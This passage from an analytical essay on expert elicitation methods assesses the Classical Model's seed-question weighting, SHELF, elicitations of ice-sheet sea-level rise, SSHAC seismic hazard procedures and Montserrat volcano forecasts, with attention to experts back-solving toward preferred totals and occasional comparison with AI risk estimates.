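| Item weights, optimised cut-off | 0.64 | 1.09 | 84% |
| The expert with the smallest error | 0.02 | 1.85 | 58% |

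Optimising the cut-off improved statistical accuracy, as intended, but made the typical error larger. With ordinary performance weights, it eliminated the gain over equal weighting. The expert whose medians were closest to the truth was usually badly calibrated, with ranges far too narrow. Across all the experts, Nane and Cooke found only a weak relationship between calibration and percentage error (a rank correlation of −0.25), so an expert can judge their own uncertainty well and still give inaccurate estimates.

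They also tried another way of measuring statistical accuracy, based on the continuous ranked probability score, which compares an expert's whole distribution with the true value. Their version works across questions with different units, but it gives the same score whether the truth falls at the 40th or the 60th percentile of an expert's distribution. An expert who guesses a little too high every time can therefore score very well. The Classical Model would give such an expert a low score, since statistical accuracy would be about 0.001 if ten out of ten truths fell between the expert's 5% and 50% values. A consistent bias is one of the main things an analyst would want to notice in risk estimates, so the newer score seems a poor choice for them unless the analyst checks for bias separately.

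### Do ten questions identify the better experts?

Performance weighting makes sense only if some experts are reliably better than others. The random expert hypothesis is that they aren't, and that differences in their scores come from passing influences such as tiredness, distraction or the luck of which questions came up. Cooke and his co-authors tested it by randomly shuffling the answers to each seed question among the experts in a panel, creating imaginary experts who each had a mixture of real people's answers. They repeated this 1,000 times per panel.

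If the hypothesis were true, the original panels would look like the shuffled ones, and their average statistical accuracy should have landed in the top 5% of shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. The researchers estimate that the hypothesis may be true in about a fifth of panels. Nane and Cooke later found that how close estimates come to the truth also depends partly on the expert. In 38 of the 49 panels, the best expert's percentage error was smaller than the best expert's typical error in the shuffled versions.

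This is strong evidence that experts differ, at least across the questions in one session. But ten questions may measure those differences too poorly for performance weights to help. In Calleo's simulations, for example, optimised weights gained little or nothing over equal ones. So rejecting the hypothesis does not also reject equal weighting, although Cooke and colleagues argue that it does because equal weights can be as good as performance weights only if the hypothesis is true.

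*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe's critique of the Classical Model, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2014), for the claim that ten seed questions are too few to establish whether an expert is calibrated. By their calculation, detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Equal weights avoid this problem because they don't have to be estimated.

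This objection holds for ranking good experts, but ten questions are enough to identify terrible ones. Suppose one expert's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time and another's do so 80% of the time. On ten independent questions, the worse expert will get at least as many hits as the better one about 38% of the time. If the worse expert's ranges contain the truth only 40% of the time, that figure drops to about 1%.

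About three quarters of the 530 experts were calibrated badly enough to fail a test of statistical accuracy at the usual 5% level. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst's. So Bolger and Rowe seem right to doubt fine distinctions between experts, and Cooke seems right that panels often contain differences too large to miss. This suggests using seed questions to exclude or heavily discount the worst experts, while being wary of a formula that gives nearly all the weight to whichever good expert happened to score highest.

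Cooke objected in his reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), that the critique did not use the public data on expert performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experimental evidence would settle whether unequal weights are useful.

An analyst can compare the two weighting methods without a randomised experiment by applying both to the same answers. But the existing studies can't show whether experts who do well on the seed questions also do well on the target questions, which are usually harder and further from available data. An experimenter could test this by including target questions with known answers and varying how closely they resemble the seed questions. Nobody has done this yet. The existing evidence comes mostly from the inventor of the seed-based method and his collaborators, but the data are open, so critics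 can run their own tests.

### SHELF against the Classical Model

Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with the Classical Model during preparations for a trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. Three specialists answered ten seed questions alone, then met and answered them again as a group. For each question, the researchers calculated the Classical Model weights from the other nine.

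| Method | Squared error (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical Model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

The Classical Model had the closest medians, and SHELF did better on the two scores that use the whole distribution. With three experts and ten questions, either result could be luck. SHELF also had the advantage of a second attempt, with a facilitator in the room to clear up misunderstandings. The paper describes the calibration score differently from Cooke, tying the degrees of freedom to the number of seed questions instead of the number of ranges. If the researchers calculated it that way, they did not quite test the standard Classical Model.

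Expert 1's case is more informative than the scores. This expert's answers were far from the others' on the four questions that asked for a number of people per 100,000, and the Classical Model gave them a weight of zero. Without those questions, Expert 1 would have had the largest weight of the three, at 0.45. The experts' views moved closer together when they discussed the questions, and the researchers suspect that the unfamiliar scale had caused the difference. Performance weighting can only exclude an expert who makes this kind of mistake, which discussion can correct. But the group's ranges were also narrower than those from mathematical pooling, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the experts had learned something or become overconfident.

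### What accuracy says about back-solving

None of these tests measured back-solving. The experts had little reason to prefer a particular number of contaminated beef samples, and their answers did not have to produce a particular total. The results support pooling distributions and discounting very badly calibrated experts when the aim is accuracy on checkable quantities.

Accuracy on seeds could still be indirect evidence of whether an expert back-solves. Someone who gives honest ranges on dull questions has shown a willingness to admit ignorance, and might also be more willing to leave an awkward product unchanged. Suppose one expert in five would back-solve, and back-solvers are half as likely as others to do well on seeds. A good seed score would then lower the chance that an expert is a back-solver from one in five to one in nine. If back-solvers do just as well as everyone else, the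 chance stays at one in five. None of the studies described here measured whether back-solvers do worse on seeds.

The link may well be weak. Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that experts often give poor probabilities in fields where they lack relevant data or feedback on their judgements. AI catastrophe is such a field, and an expert with little else to go on can more easily rely on a remembered total.

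Agreement among the experts can't replace this missing evidence. Cooke checked whether experts' ranges contained or missed the same true values. Agreement accompanied good calibration in panels that were accurate overall and bad calibration in panels that weren't. A reader who doesn't already know whether the panel is right therefore learns little from its members' agreement.

The three specialists in the motor neurone study had a stake in the answer and a way to adjust their inputs. All three had been involved in developing or studying the new test, and two had helped write the trial's grant application. After they gave their private estimates for the trial, the software used them to calculate the proportion of patients whom the existing test would miss at first but detect six months later. An expert who thought the existing test would detect 60% of patients immediately, and half of the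 rest after six months, would see an implied figure of 20%. If the figure looked wrong, the software listed which inputs to change to raise or lower it.

That could be a useful coherence check or could encourage the expert to back-solve, depending on how well the expert knew the implied figure. Williams and colleagues don't report whether anyone changed an input. If they had kept the estimates from before and after the check, they could later compare both with the trial's results to see whether any adjustments helped. Repeating this with many panels would also show whether experts with good seed scores are less optimistic about their own inventions.

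## Expert elicitation of sea-level rise from ice sheets

The biggest uncertainty in forecasts of sea level is how much ice Greenland and Antarctica will lose. Researchers have twice used the Classical Model to estimate this, each time asking glaciologists about parts of the problem and calculating the total from their answers. The glaciologists almost certainly knew other people's estimates of the total, so the two studies show how an established protocol works when experts may have adjusted their answers to reach a particular total.

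*Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) explains why computer models couldn't settle how much ice sheets will raise sea level. In the 1990s, satellites recorded rapid changes in ice flow in West Antarctica and Greenland that no model of the time reproduced. Conditions underneath an ice sheet affect how it responds to warming, but scientists will probably never be able to observe them properly. Even for surface melting in Greenland, which scientists understand fairly well, models given identical weather for 1980 to 2012 differed by a factor of three. Experts can also draw on evidence that is hard to build into a model. For example, about 14,500 years ago the sea rose by 2 to 4 cm a year for several centuries, so at least one ice sheet must have become unstable, though the source and cause are unclear.

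### The 2013 study

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, left rapid changes in ice flow out of its 2007 projections. Bamber and Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, tried to fill that gap. They invited 26 experts in 2010, of whom 14 answered, and 13 of those answered the same questions again in 2012. The experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% values for how fast each ice sheet (Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica) would be raising sea level in 2100.

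The experts also answered four seed questions. One asked how much mass Iceland's main glaciers and ice caps had gained or lost in 2009–2010. Four seeds are too few to separate good experts from bad ones. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges miss half the answers, with the hits and misses split evenly above and below the medians. With four seeds, the Classical Model's formula gives that expert a statistical accuracy of 0.25, out of a best possible 0.84. With 16 seeds, the same expert would score 0.001. Bamber and Aspinall acknowledged that more seeds would have been better.

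Bamber and Aspinall then combined the three ice sheets' rates into one total. They fitted a curve to each ice sheet's pooled values and assumed that the rates had a correlation of 0.7 between Greenland and West Antarctica and −0.2 between each of those and East Antarctica. They also assumed that the combined rate would increase linearly from 0.9 mm a year to its 2100 value. This gave a median sea-level rise of 29 cm from 2010 to 2100 and a 95th percentile of 84 cm.

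### The dispute over the 84 cm

De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, objected that the 84 cm depended heavily on choices the experts hadn't made. For example, the fitted curves need a lowest possible value, and nobody had asked the experts for one. The 95th percentile rose to 117 cm when de Vries and van de Wal chose the value that made each curve pass exactly through the pooled answers, and fell to 70 cm when they set the value at −3 mm a year for every ice sheet.

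The choice of curve gives an analyst room to back-solve even if every expert is honest. Nothing suggests that Bamber and Aspinall did so, but someone who wanted a frightening or reassuring figure could have picked a curve that produced it. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments* describes a similar problem with projections for Antarctica, which depended considerably on how the analysts interpreted the experts' answers, especially at the extremes. Analysts should fix both the curves and the weights in advance.

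De Vries and van de Wal also thought that performance weighting hid how much the experts disagreed. Their alternative weighted every expert equally. They repeatedly drew low, middle and high values for each ice sheet from the spread of the experts' answers, calculated a total each time, and took the median result at each percentile. The 95th percentile fell from 84 to 53 cm, though the median rose from 29 to 35 cm.

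Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, replied that this was an unorthodox way of averaging the experts' percentiles. When they averaged percentiles in 33 panels with seed questions, the result failed a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level in 18 of them. They also corrected the critique's claim that the weights took account of the experts' ratings of their own expertise. The questionnaire had asked for these ratings, but the weighting didn't use them.

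In *Response to commentary* (2016), de Vries and van de Wal pointed to a statement in the original supplement that experts' self-ratings on the seed questions were "completely uncorrelated" with their performance weights. They also noted that only five of the 13 experts had a non-negligible weight, and that they could not reproduce the pooled averages from the published tables.

Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke had the stronger argument about pooling, since averaging percentiles has a poor record. But performance weighting's good record across many panels doesn't show that four questions were enough to identify the right five experts in this one. The critics' point about the choice of curves is also valid, and Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke accepted that other choices were possible.

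### The 2019 study

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, removed several of these weaknesses. They held two-day workshops in early 2018, with 13 experts in Washington and nine near London, and used 16 seed questions. They asked the experts how much each process would add to sea level by a given date, so they didn't have to convert rates into totals.

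The experts judged three processes for each ice sheet: accumulation (mostly snowfall, which lowers sea level), runoff of meltwater, and discharge of ice into the ocean. They did this for 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300 under two scenarios, in which warming levels off in 2100 at 2 °C or 5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. The organisers specified temperatures instead of emissions, so the answers didn't depend on how strongly each expert thought the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

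The experts also judged how the processes depend on one another. For example, the organisers asked each expert how likely runoff from Greenland was to exceed the expert's median estimate if discharge exceeded its median, then asked the same about the 95th percentiles. For unrelated processes, the answers would be 50% and 5%. An expert who thinks that extreme warming would drive both processes might answer 80% to both questions. The organisers asked about ten pairs of processes within ice sheets and three links between ice sheets, and built a separate joint distribution for each expert.

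The experts' judgements about dependence between the processes made a large difference to the extremes. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, reanalysed the answers for 2100 at +5 °C. Treating the processes as independent gave a 1% chance that the ice sheets would add more than 2 m to sea level. Including the dependence judgements raised that chance to 4.8%, although the average rise barely changed. Carlsmith dealt with dependence by having forecasters judge each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, so they must work out in their heads the dependence that the ice-sheet experts judged in separate questions.

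Two experts had misunderstood the definitions or the baseline, so the organisers dropped their answers and scored the other 20. Only eight had a statistical accuracy above 0.01, and the published result combines their answers, weighted by performance. An optimised cut-off would have left only two experts, both from the Washington workshop, so Bamber and colleagues chose 0.01 partly to keep both workshops represented. Even so, those two had 58% of the weight, and the effective number of experts was about five. Kurowicka and colleagues found that the two disagreed sharply, with one expecting an average of 79 cm by 2100 at +5 °C and the other 43 cm.

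For 2100, the pooled median for the ice sheets' contribution was 26 cm at +2 °C, with a 95th percentile of 81 cm. At +5 °C, the figures were 51 cm and 178 cm. After adding the expansion of warming seawater and other sources, Bamber and colleagues estimated a 95th percentile of 238 cm for total sea-level rise at +5 °C.

Bamber and colleagues' supplement shows how much the weighting mattered. The figures below are in centimetres for 2100 and exclude the roughly 8 cm that the ice sheets would add by continuing to lose ice at their 2000–2010 rate.

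| Pool | Median, +2 °C | 95th percentile, +2 °C | Median, +5 °C | 95th percentile, +5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight experts, performance weights | 18 | 73 | 43 | 170 |
| The same eight, equal weights | 17 | 75 | 46 | 179 |
| Two experts, optimised cut-off, processes independent | 24 | 64 | 51 | 130 |
| All 20 experts, equal weights, processes independent | 31 | 78 | 81 | 177 |

The choice of the eight experts mattered a great deal, but their weights hardly did. At +5 °C, the average rise was 63 cm across the eight and 86 cm across all 20, so the 12 excluded experts must have expected about a metre on average. Their ranges had done badly on the seed questions, which is a good reason to discount them but isn't evidence for or against back-solving.

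On the seed questions, the performance-weighted pool of eight experts had a statistical accuracy of 0.63, compared with 0.13 for the equally weighted pool of all 20. Both scores are acceptable, but the test favours performance weighting because the weights were set using the same questions.

### Totals the experts had already seen

Neither study's published method includes a step to address back-solving, and the organisers of the 2018 workshops gave the experts figures they could have worked backwards from. Four months before the first workshop, they sent every expert a briefing note that explained the method using results from a pilot study. A table in the note gave the total sea-level rise from all the ice sheets by 2100 at +3 °C. The median was 29 cm and the 95th percentile was 79 cm with performance weights, compared with 58 cm and 112 cm with equal weights.

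A straight line between the workshops' pooled answers for +2 °C and +5 °C gives a median of about 26 cm at +3 °C and a 95th percentile of about 105 cm. The median is close to the pilot's performance-weighted figure, but the upper end is a third higher. The similar medians could come from anchoring or from glaciologists reading the same research.

On the second day, the organisers showed the experts preliminary pooled distributions and let them revise their answers. Bamber and colleagues report that few did, so there was little late adjustment towards the group's result. But an expert who had already chosen component estimates to fit a total would have had no reason to revise them.

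The experts could also have been aiming for published IPCC projections. The 2013 report gave a likely range of 6 to 35 cm for the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 under high emissions. After adjusting for temperature, Bamber and colleagues put the top of their likely range at 94 cm, so the experts clearly weren't aiming for the IPCC's figure, though some may have wanted to correct it. They also knew about a 2016 model in which tall ice cliffs collapse into the sea, and one of its two authors, Rob DeConto, took part in the Washington workshop. Bamber and colleagues think this research probably helped raise the estimates.

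An expert who found the 2016 model convincing was right to raise their estimate of Antarctic discharge, but nobody could tell from the final answers whether an expert had done this or worked backwards from a total. The model's projection of Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 has since fallen, from 105 cm in the first version to a 95th percentile of 60 cm in a 2021 version.

The calculation gave some accidental protection against working backwards from a chosen total. It adds the ice-sheet contributions, whereas Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his premises, so raising five of them by 14% doubles his total. If an expert took the pooled averages at +5 °C, raised every runoff and discharge figure by 14%, and lowered every accumulation figure by 14%, the average total would go from 59 to 69 cm, and doubling it would take changes that colleagues would notice.

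The final distribution is also hard to work out by hand. At +5 °C, the pooled medians for the three ice sheets add up to 35 cm, but the median of their sum is 43 cm. The 95th percentiles add up to 230 cm, but the 95th percentile of the sum is 170 cm, because the ice sheets are unlikely to reach their extremes together. An expert could aim roughly at a median but would struggle to hit a particular 95th percentile. Someone who just wanted a more alarming upper end could still raise the 95th percentile for West Antarctic discharge, where there is least evidence to contradict them.

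Neither study asked the experts for a direct estimate of the total. De Vries and van de Wal considered this a missed consistency check in the 2013 study, and they were right as far as accuracy is concerned. But asking for the total first would have encouraged experts to fit the parts to it. An analyst could get the consistency check without that risk by asking for the total only after locking the answers for the parts.

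The 2013 study also included another useful check, almost by accident. In the second round, Bamber and Aspinall asked the experts not to look at their 2010 answers, and all of them said they hadn't. The pooled results from the two rounds were very similar. Inputs chosen to fit a total are harder to remember for two years than for an afternoon, so this is some evidence that the answers reflected stable views. It doesn't rule out that the experts remained attached to a particular total and fitted their inputs to it again.

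*Supporting data and files for PNAS paper* (2019) makes the 2018 experts' anonymous answers public, so anyone could calculate the total each expert's answers imply and compare it with the projections available at the time. If several totals almost exactly matched the same published figure at the same temperature, that would suggest, but not prove, that the experts had worked backwards from it.

### How the IPCC used the results

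The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) kept the elicited projections separate from its main ones. Its chart of sea-level projections shows estimates based on processes in which the IPCC has medium confidence. It uses lighter shading for low-confidence projections that use either the 2019 elicitation or the ice-cliff model. The chart also includes a 2020 survey of sea-level experts. The IPCC also used the elicitation to estimate when the sea will pass particular heights.

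Readers can therefore see how far the experts' total differs from the modelled one. But the elicitation doesn't independently support the ice-cliff model's projections, because the experts had read about that model before they answered.

Kurowicka and colleagues object to the term "deep uncertainty", which the IPCC uses for the spread between these projections, calling it a "fig leaf" for a return to unstructured judgement. They argue that risk analysts have always worked without enough data, and that the answer is to elicit probabilities carefully and test the experts. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* is more doubtful, accepting that expert probabilities can be valuable when analysts can calibrate them against known data, but noting that such calibration is difficult for processes that nobody has observed or understands well.

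More recent work for the IPCC's next assessment leans towards the doubters. Participants at a November 2025 workshop recommended dropping the phrase "low-likelihood, high-impact outcome" because it wrongly suggests that the IPCC has assessed the likelihood and found it low. The workshop's report, *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (World Climate Research Programme and IPCC, 2026), instead proposes a term for events "whose probability is not well known". Its summary of methods doesn't include expert elicitation. It covers observations, models, statistical tools and storylines, which describe how an event could unfold without giving it a probability.

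### What glaciologists have that AI forecasters lack

The glaciologists were estimating changes in processes that people already measure. The organisers gave them a starting rate of 0.76 mm of sea-level rise a year for 2000 to 2010, and a later study based on observations put it at 0.79 mm. An expert who wanted a much higher total had to explain how ice loss would speed up enough to produce it. Nobody has a comparable starting rate for AI systems permanently disempowering humanity.

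Physics also limits plausible estimates of sea-level rise, whereas the probabilities of most of Carlsmith's premises have no firm limits other than 0 and 1. Greenland and Antarctica hold enough ice to raise the sea by about 65 m, and the ancient record shows that seas have risen by up to 4 m in a century, so an estimate of 10 m by 2100 would need an extraordinary explanation.

The experts still didn't all use the same definitions. Four of the 22 counted all the ice that would flow into the ocean, including ice that already displaces seawater and so wouldn't raise sea level. One of the four had a large weight, and the organisers used an ice-sheet model to correct that expert's figures. They could do this because the mistake had a physical meaning, and they published the reason for the correction. No model can convert one AI forecaster's answer into another's if the two mean different things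 by "disempowerment".

Glaciology also has plenty of seed questions close to the subject. They are less helpful at the extremes, since knowing about Icelandic glaciers doesn't show that someone can judge the collapse of an Antarctic ice cliff. Some of the target questions will eventually have answers too. Satellite measurements will show whether the ice sheets' contribution by 2050 falls within the experts' pooled 90% range, which is 1 to 27 cm at the lower temperature and 1 to 38 cm at the higher one.

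## Expert elicitation of earthquake and volcanic hazard

Glaciologists must wait until 2050 for a first answer to their target questions, but volcanologists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat got answers to theirs within a year. The organisers there scored their experts on seed questions and later checked the forecasts against what the volcano did. Engineers who protect nuclear plants from earthquakes may never get an answer, because they worry about shaking so strong that it might occur at a site once in 10,000 years. Earthquake specialists have come to rely on reviewers who watch a team justify each input.

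### How analysts calculate earthquake hazard

US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules require anyone who wants to build a nuclear plant to account for uncertainty in the shaking it must survive. The NRC lists probabilistic seismic hazard analysis as a suitable method. The analyst needs to know where earthquakes start and how often, how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size, and how the soil and rock at the site change that shaking. For each source of earthquakes, the analyst multiplies the yearly rate of earthquakes by the chance that an earthquake there shakes the site harder than a chosen level. Adding the results for all the sources gives the yearly rate of shaking above that level.

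Suppose a fault produces a large earthquake once every 1,000 years, and each one has a 30% chance of shaking a site to at least a given level. Large earthquakes then cause shaking that strong 0.001 × 0.30 = 0.0003 times a year. Smaller earthquakes nearby happen once every 50 years and each have a 0.5% chance of doing the same, which adds 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001. The total is 0.0004 times a year, or once in 2,500 years.

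Experts disagree about most of these inputs, so analysts arrange the alternatives in a logic tree, where each branch is a model or value with a weight. They calculate the hazard for every combination of branches and take the weighted average. Analysts can easily back-solve by adjusting the weights. If one ground-motion model implies 0.0002 a year and another implies 0.0010, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give an average of 0.0004. A team that wanted 0.0003 could change the weights to 0.875 and 0.125, and it would be hard to prove that the second pair was less reasonable than the first.

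### The Livermore and EPRI studies

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, each ran analyses of this kind for nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. Both relied on panels of experts, and their average hazard estimates differed significantly.

According to *Risk Engineering Inc Summary Issues*, part of a 1992 US Department of Energy standard, Livermore used more ground-motion models than EPRI did, and its models covered a wide range of opinion. The two studies also weighted their models very differently and elicited their experts' opinions in different ways. Their medians agreed much better than their averages, usually to within a factor of two.

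Livermore's average was sensitive to its highest results, where a single expert can matter a great deal. Analysts began comparing the two studies both with and without one Livermore expert on attenuation, the weakening of shaking with distance. A hypothetical panel shows why they might do this. Four experts' inputs imply strong shaking once in 100,000 years, and a fifth's imply it once in 1,000 years. The average of the five rates is about once in 4,800 years, with 96% of it coming from the fifth expert, but the median is still once in 100,000 years.

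One expert who wanted to shift the average could therefore raise it greatly but lower it only slightly. If all five experts had started with an estimate of once in 100,000 years and one had then dropped to zero, the average would have fallen by only a fifth. Reporting the median removes most of this influence, but it also means ignoring the fifth expert even when that expert is right.

NRC, DOE and EPRI sponsored the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Its original task was to reconcile the two studies, according to the US National Research Council, which reviewed its work. The committee concluded that differences between studies commonly came from process rather than technical disagreements. So its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concentrated instead on how future studies should use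 experts.

### Roles, workshops and study levels

NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) is the current version of the procedure. A study should produce a best estimate and a distribution around it that covers every interpretation the team considers technically defensible.

Participants have separate roles. Resource experts present data without arguing for a model, while proponent experts argue for a particular model and answer challenges to it. A technical integration team then builds the logic tree and sets the weights, so an expert who attends only as a proponent doesn't set the weight of the model they argue for. Team members must judge every model impartially, including their own. They may step out of that role to defend their own work if everyone knows they are doing so, and the NRC reports that some have ended up proposing that a study not use their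 models.

A participatory peer review panel follows the work from the project plan on. Its members attend the workshops, send observers to the team's working meetings and write comments that the team's leaders must answer in writing. The study is complete only when the panel issues a closure letter. The reviewers are supposed to ask whether the team has justified its weights, even if they would have chosen different ones.

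NRC defines four levels of study:

| Level | Who builds the logic tree | What the level adds | Peer reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team | Literature review and sensitivity analysis | At least two |
| 2 | A small team, or several | Contact with outside experts, feedback on a preliminary model | At least two |
| 3 | A team of five or more | Three formal workshops | Ideally five |
| 4 | Several experts or teams, each building its own tree | A facilitator who combines the trees | Ideally five |

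The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regards SSHAC Levels 3 and 4 as equally reassuring. When it asked US nuclear plants to re-evaluate their earthquake hazard after the Fukushima disaster, their owners used Level 3 studies. A Level 3 team agrees on one logic tree, so if the whole team shared a target answer, the study would contain no other tree to compare with theirs. At Level 4, an unusual tree stands out, but the facilitator generally gives the trees equal weight, so one very high answer can again dominate the average.

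The first workshop covers the issues that matter most to the hazard and the data available on them. Proponents debate their models at the second workshop. The team builds a preliminary model before the third workshop, where it sees the hazard results and answers the reviewers' questions.

### Hazard feedback

During hazard feedback, the people choosing the inputs learn what hazard estimates those inputs imply. This could help them check that their judgments are coherent, but it could also show someone working backwards from a desired answer how far the result still is from it.

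On the second possibility, NRC warns that comparing early results with what counts as a "high" or "low" hazard site can lead experts to build a model "such that it achieves a predetermined hazard result". It names several places a target might come from, including earlier studies of the same site, estimates for nearby sites, and a reactor design already approved for a certain level of shaking. If the study finds stronger shaking than that, the design no longer fits the site, so people may be tempted to keep the hazard estimate below that level.

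NRC's remedy is to hide the absolute numbers early on. Before the first workshop, the analyst divides every level of shaking by the level in a base case. If the base case gives a peak acceleration of 0.4 g at a yearly frequency of 1 in 10,000 and an alternative model gives 0.6 g, the team sees only 1 and 1.5. It learns that the choice of model matters, but not how dangerous the site is. This is a mild form of the blind analysis physicists use. It won't stop someone who just wants a lower hazard, because the team can still see which model gives the lower value. If the base case came from a published study, anyone could also look up its value and undo the division.

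NRC recommends showing the team the actual hazard results at the third workshop, because the team may need them to finish its model. But when the reactor design is already approved, NRC also says it is "very important" that evaluators don't know the numerical results mid-project. It's hard to see how a team could follow both recommendations, since it still has to finalise its model after the third workshop. The feedback also includes charts of how much each branch of the logic tree changes the result, so anyone trying to get the hazard under the reactor's limit could see which weights to change.

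After the workshop, the team may revise its model as it thinks appropriate. NRC says feedback is for deciding which parts of the model deserve more work, not for artificially truncating or limiting the models. Nobody has to change an assessment because of the feedback, and a team that makes large revisions may need another round. The team then briefs the reviewers on its final model. NRC suggests treating the model as "locked down" once the team sends the analyst a hazard input document, which lists every branch and weight. The team therefore sees a preliminary calculation before its inputs are fixed, but it can't adjust them in response to the final one.

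### What the final report leaves out

The team must document the data and models it considered, justify its weights, and explain why it excluded any model that other scientists had proposed. An outside reviewer should be able to reproduce the calculation. This level of documentation alone would be a big improvement on AI risk estimates that give six probabilities with a paragraph on each.

The NRC recommends that teams not document their preliminary models in detail in the final report, because experts who have spent weeks defending an early model in writing may become reluctant to change it. This is sensible advice against anchoring, but it also makes back-solving harder to catch. For example, readers get a full justification for a weight of 0.125 but may never learn that it was 0.25 until the team saw the hazard results.

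Teams could fix this with little extra work, because they already produce a hazard input document for the preliminary model as well as the final one. The preliminary document lists branches and weights without justifying them, so nobody has invested much in defending it. If the team published both versions and gave a reason for each change, readers could see which inputs moved after the feedback, and in which direction. They still couldn't tell whether a change came from a coherence check or from back-solving, but they would know which changes to ask about. NRC suggests that regulators ask how the team used sensitivity studies to refine its branches or weights, and a regulator with both documents could check the answer.

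The reviewers provide some protection in the meantime, since at least one of them should attend each formal working meeting. They can notice when someone argues for a weight by citing the hazard curve. They can't do much about a team member who privately prefers a lower hazard and has a respectable technical argument for every change, because the procedure requires only such an argument.

NRC distinguishes deliberate attempts to affect the outcome from unconscious biases such as anchoring, and most of its advice concerns the unconscious kind. It says studies show the most effective remedy is to make experts aware of these biases and encourage them to resist them. That seems optimistic, since even paying people for accuracy didn't reduce anchoring in the wheel-of-fortune experiment.

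Funding is another concern, because the sponsor pays for the study, owns the results and may later use them in a licence application. NRC lets the sponsor watch the workshops but not intervene, except to answer questions or change the schedule and deliverables. Still, the sponsor appoints the project manager, who signs the contracts with the team and the reviewers. NRC relies on disclosure of conflicts of interest and on reviewers acting as individuals rather than for their employers.

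### Scored experts on Montserrat

Volcanologists turned to formal elicitation after scientists disagreed publicly in 1976 about whether La Soufrière, a restless volcano on Guadeloupe, would have a major eruption. According to Sparks and Aspinall's *Volcanic Activity*, the authorities followed the more cautious scientists' advice and evacuated the area for three months, which cost several hundred million dollars. There was no major eruption, but Sparks and Aspinall still think the cautious scientists had understood the uncertainties better.

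In 1994, Gordon Woo and Willy Aspinall, who later worked on the ice-sheet studies, proposed that volcanologists use the Classical Model in volcanic crises. The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat began erupting the next year, after 400 quiet years. The scientists there disagreed widely about what it would do, and the monitoring team kept changing. *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) describes the eruption as the first volcanic emergency in which anyone used a formal elicitation procedure.

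The experts discussed the evidence before answering, and could discuss it again if their answers were far apart. The organisers used seed questions from volcanology to weight the experts and to test the pooled answers. They also broke hard questions into easier parts. Where they had computer models, they used them, so the experts only had to judge the models' uncertain inputs.

*Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) describes how this became a routine. A committee met about every six months and usually judged the probabilities of 10 to 30 scenarios, such as a large collapse of the lava dome or a sideways blast, typically for the year ahead. A simulation combined these probabilities with census data to estimate risks, such as a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance that the volcano would kill someone living in a particular zone.

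An expert couldn't easily work out how one answer would change the overall risk figure. But the previous figure was public, and the committee reported each time whether the risk had risen, fallen or stayed the same. It also kept its method unchanged from 1997, because a new method could have shifted the figures and confused the public. The last total was therefore easy to remember, and an expert who expected "no change" could have leaned towards inputs that fitted. An expert who dreaded a repeat of June 1997, when the volcano killed nineteen people, might also have preferred a figure that kept people out of the danger zone.

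### Checking the Montserrat forecasts

The committee compared its probabilities with what happened, which no AI risk panel can yet do for catastrophe. Aspinall and Wadge tested 110 scenario probabilities. They class 75 as life-critical and report that 83% of those, or about 62, beat an "uninformed" baseline forecast.

They used the Brier Skill Score, which for a single forecast is

1 − (p − o)² / (b − o)²

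where p is the forecast probability, b is the baseline probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A positive score means that the forecast was closer to the outcome than the baseline was.

Aspinall and Wadge don't define the baseline in their chapter, and the meaning of a positive score depends on it. If the baseline was 50%, a forecast scores positively whenever it gives more than 50% to an event that happens or less than 50% to one that doesn't. A forecast of 40% for an event that didn't happen would score 0.36, and a forecast of 10% would score 0.96. Most of the dramatic things a volcano might do in a given year don't happen, so a forecaster could collect many positive scores just by giving low probabilities to everything. A baseline taken from the history of similar volcanoes would be much harder to beat.

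The share of positive scores also doesn't show how badly the other forecasts failed. The 13 or so that scored worse than the baseline could have been slightly off, or they could have concerned the year's most dangerous events. Aspinall and Wadge did not compare performance weights with equal weights, so the record supports the whole process and not the weighting in particular. They accept that the score has limitations.

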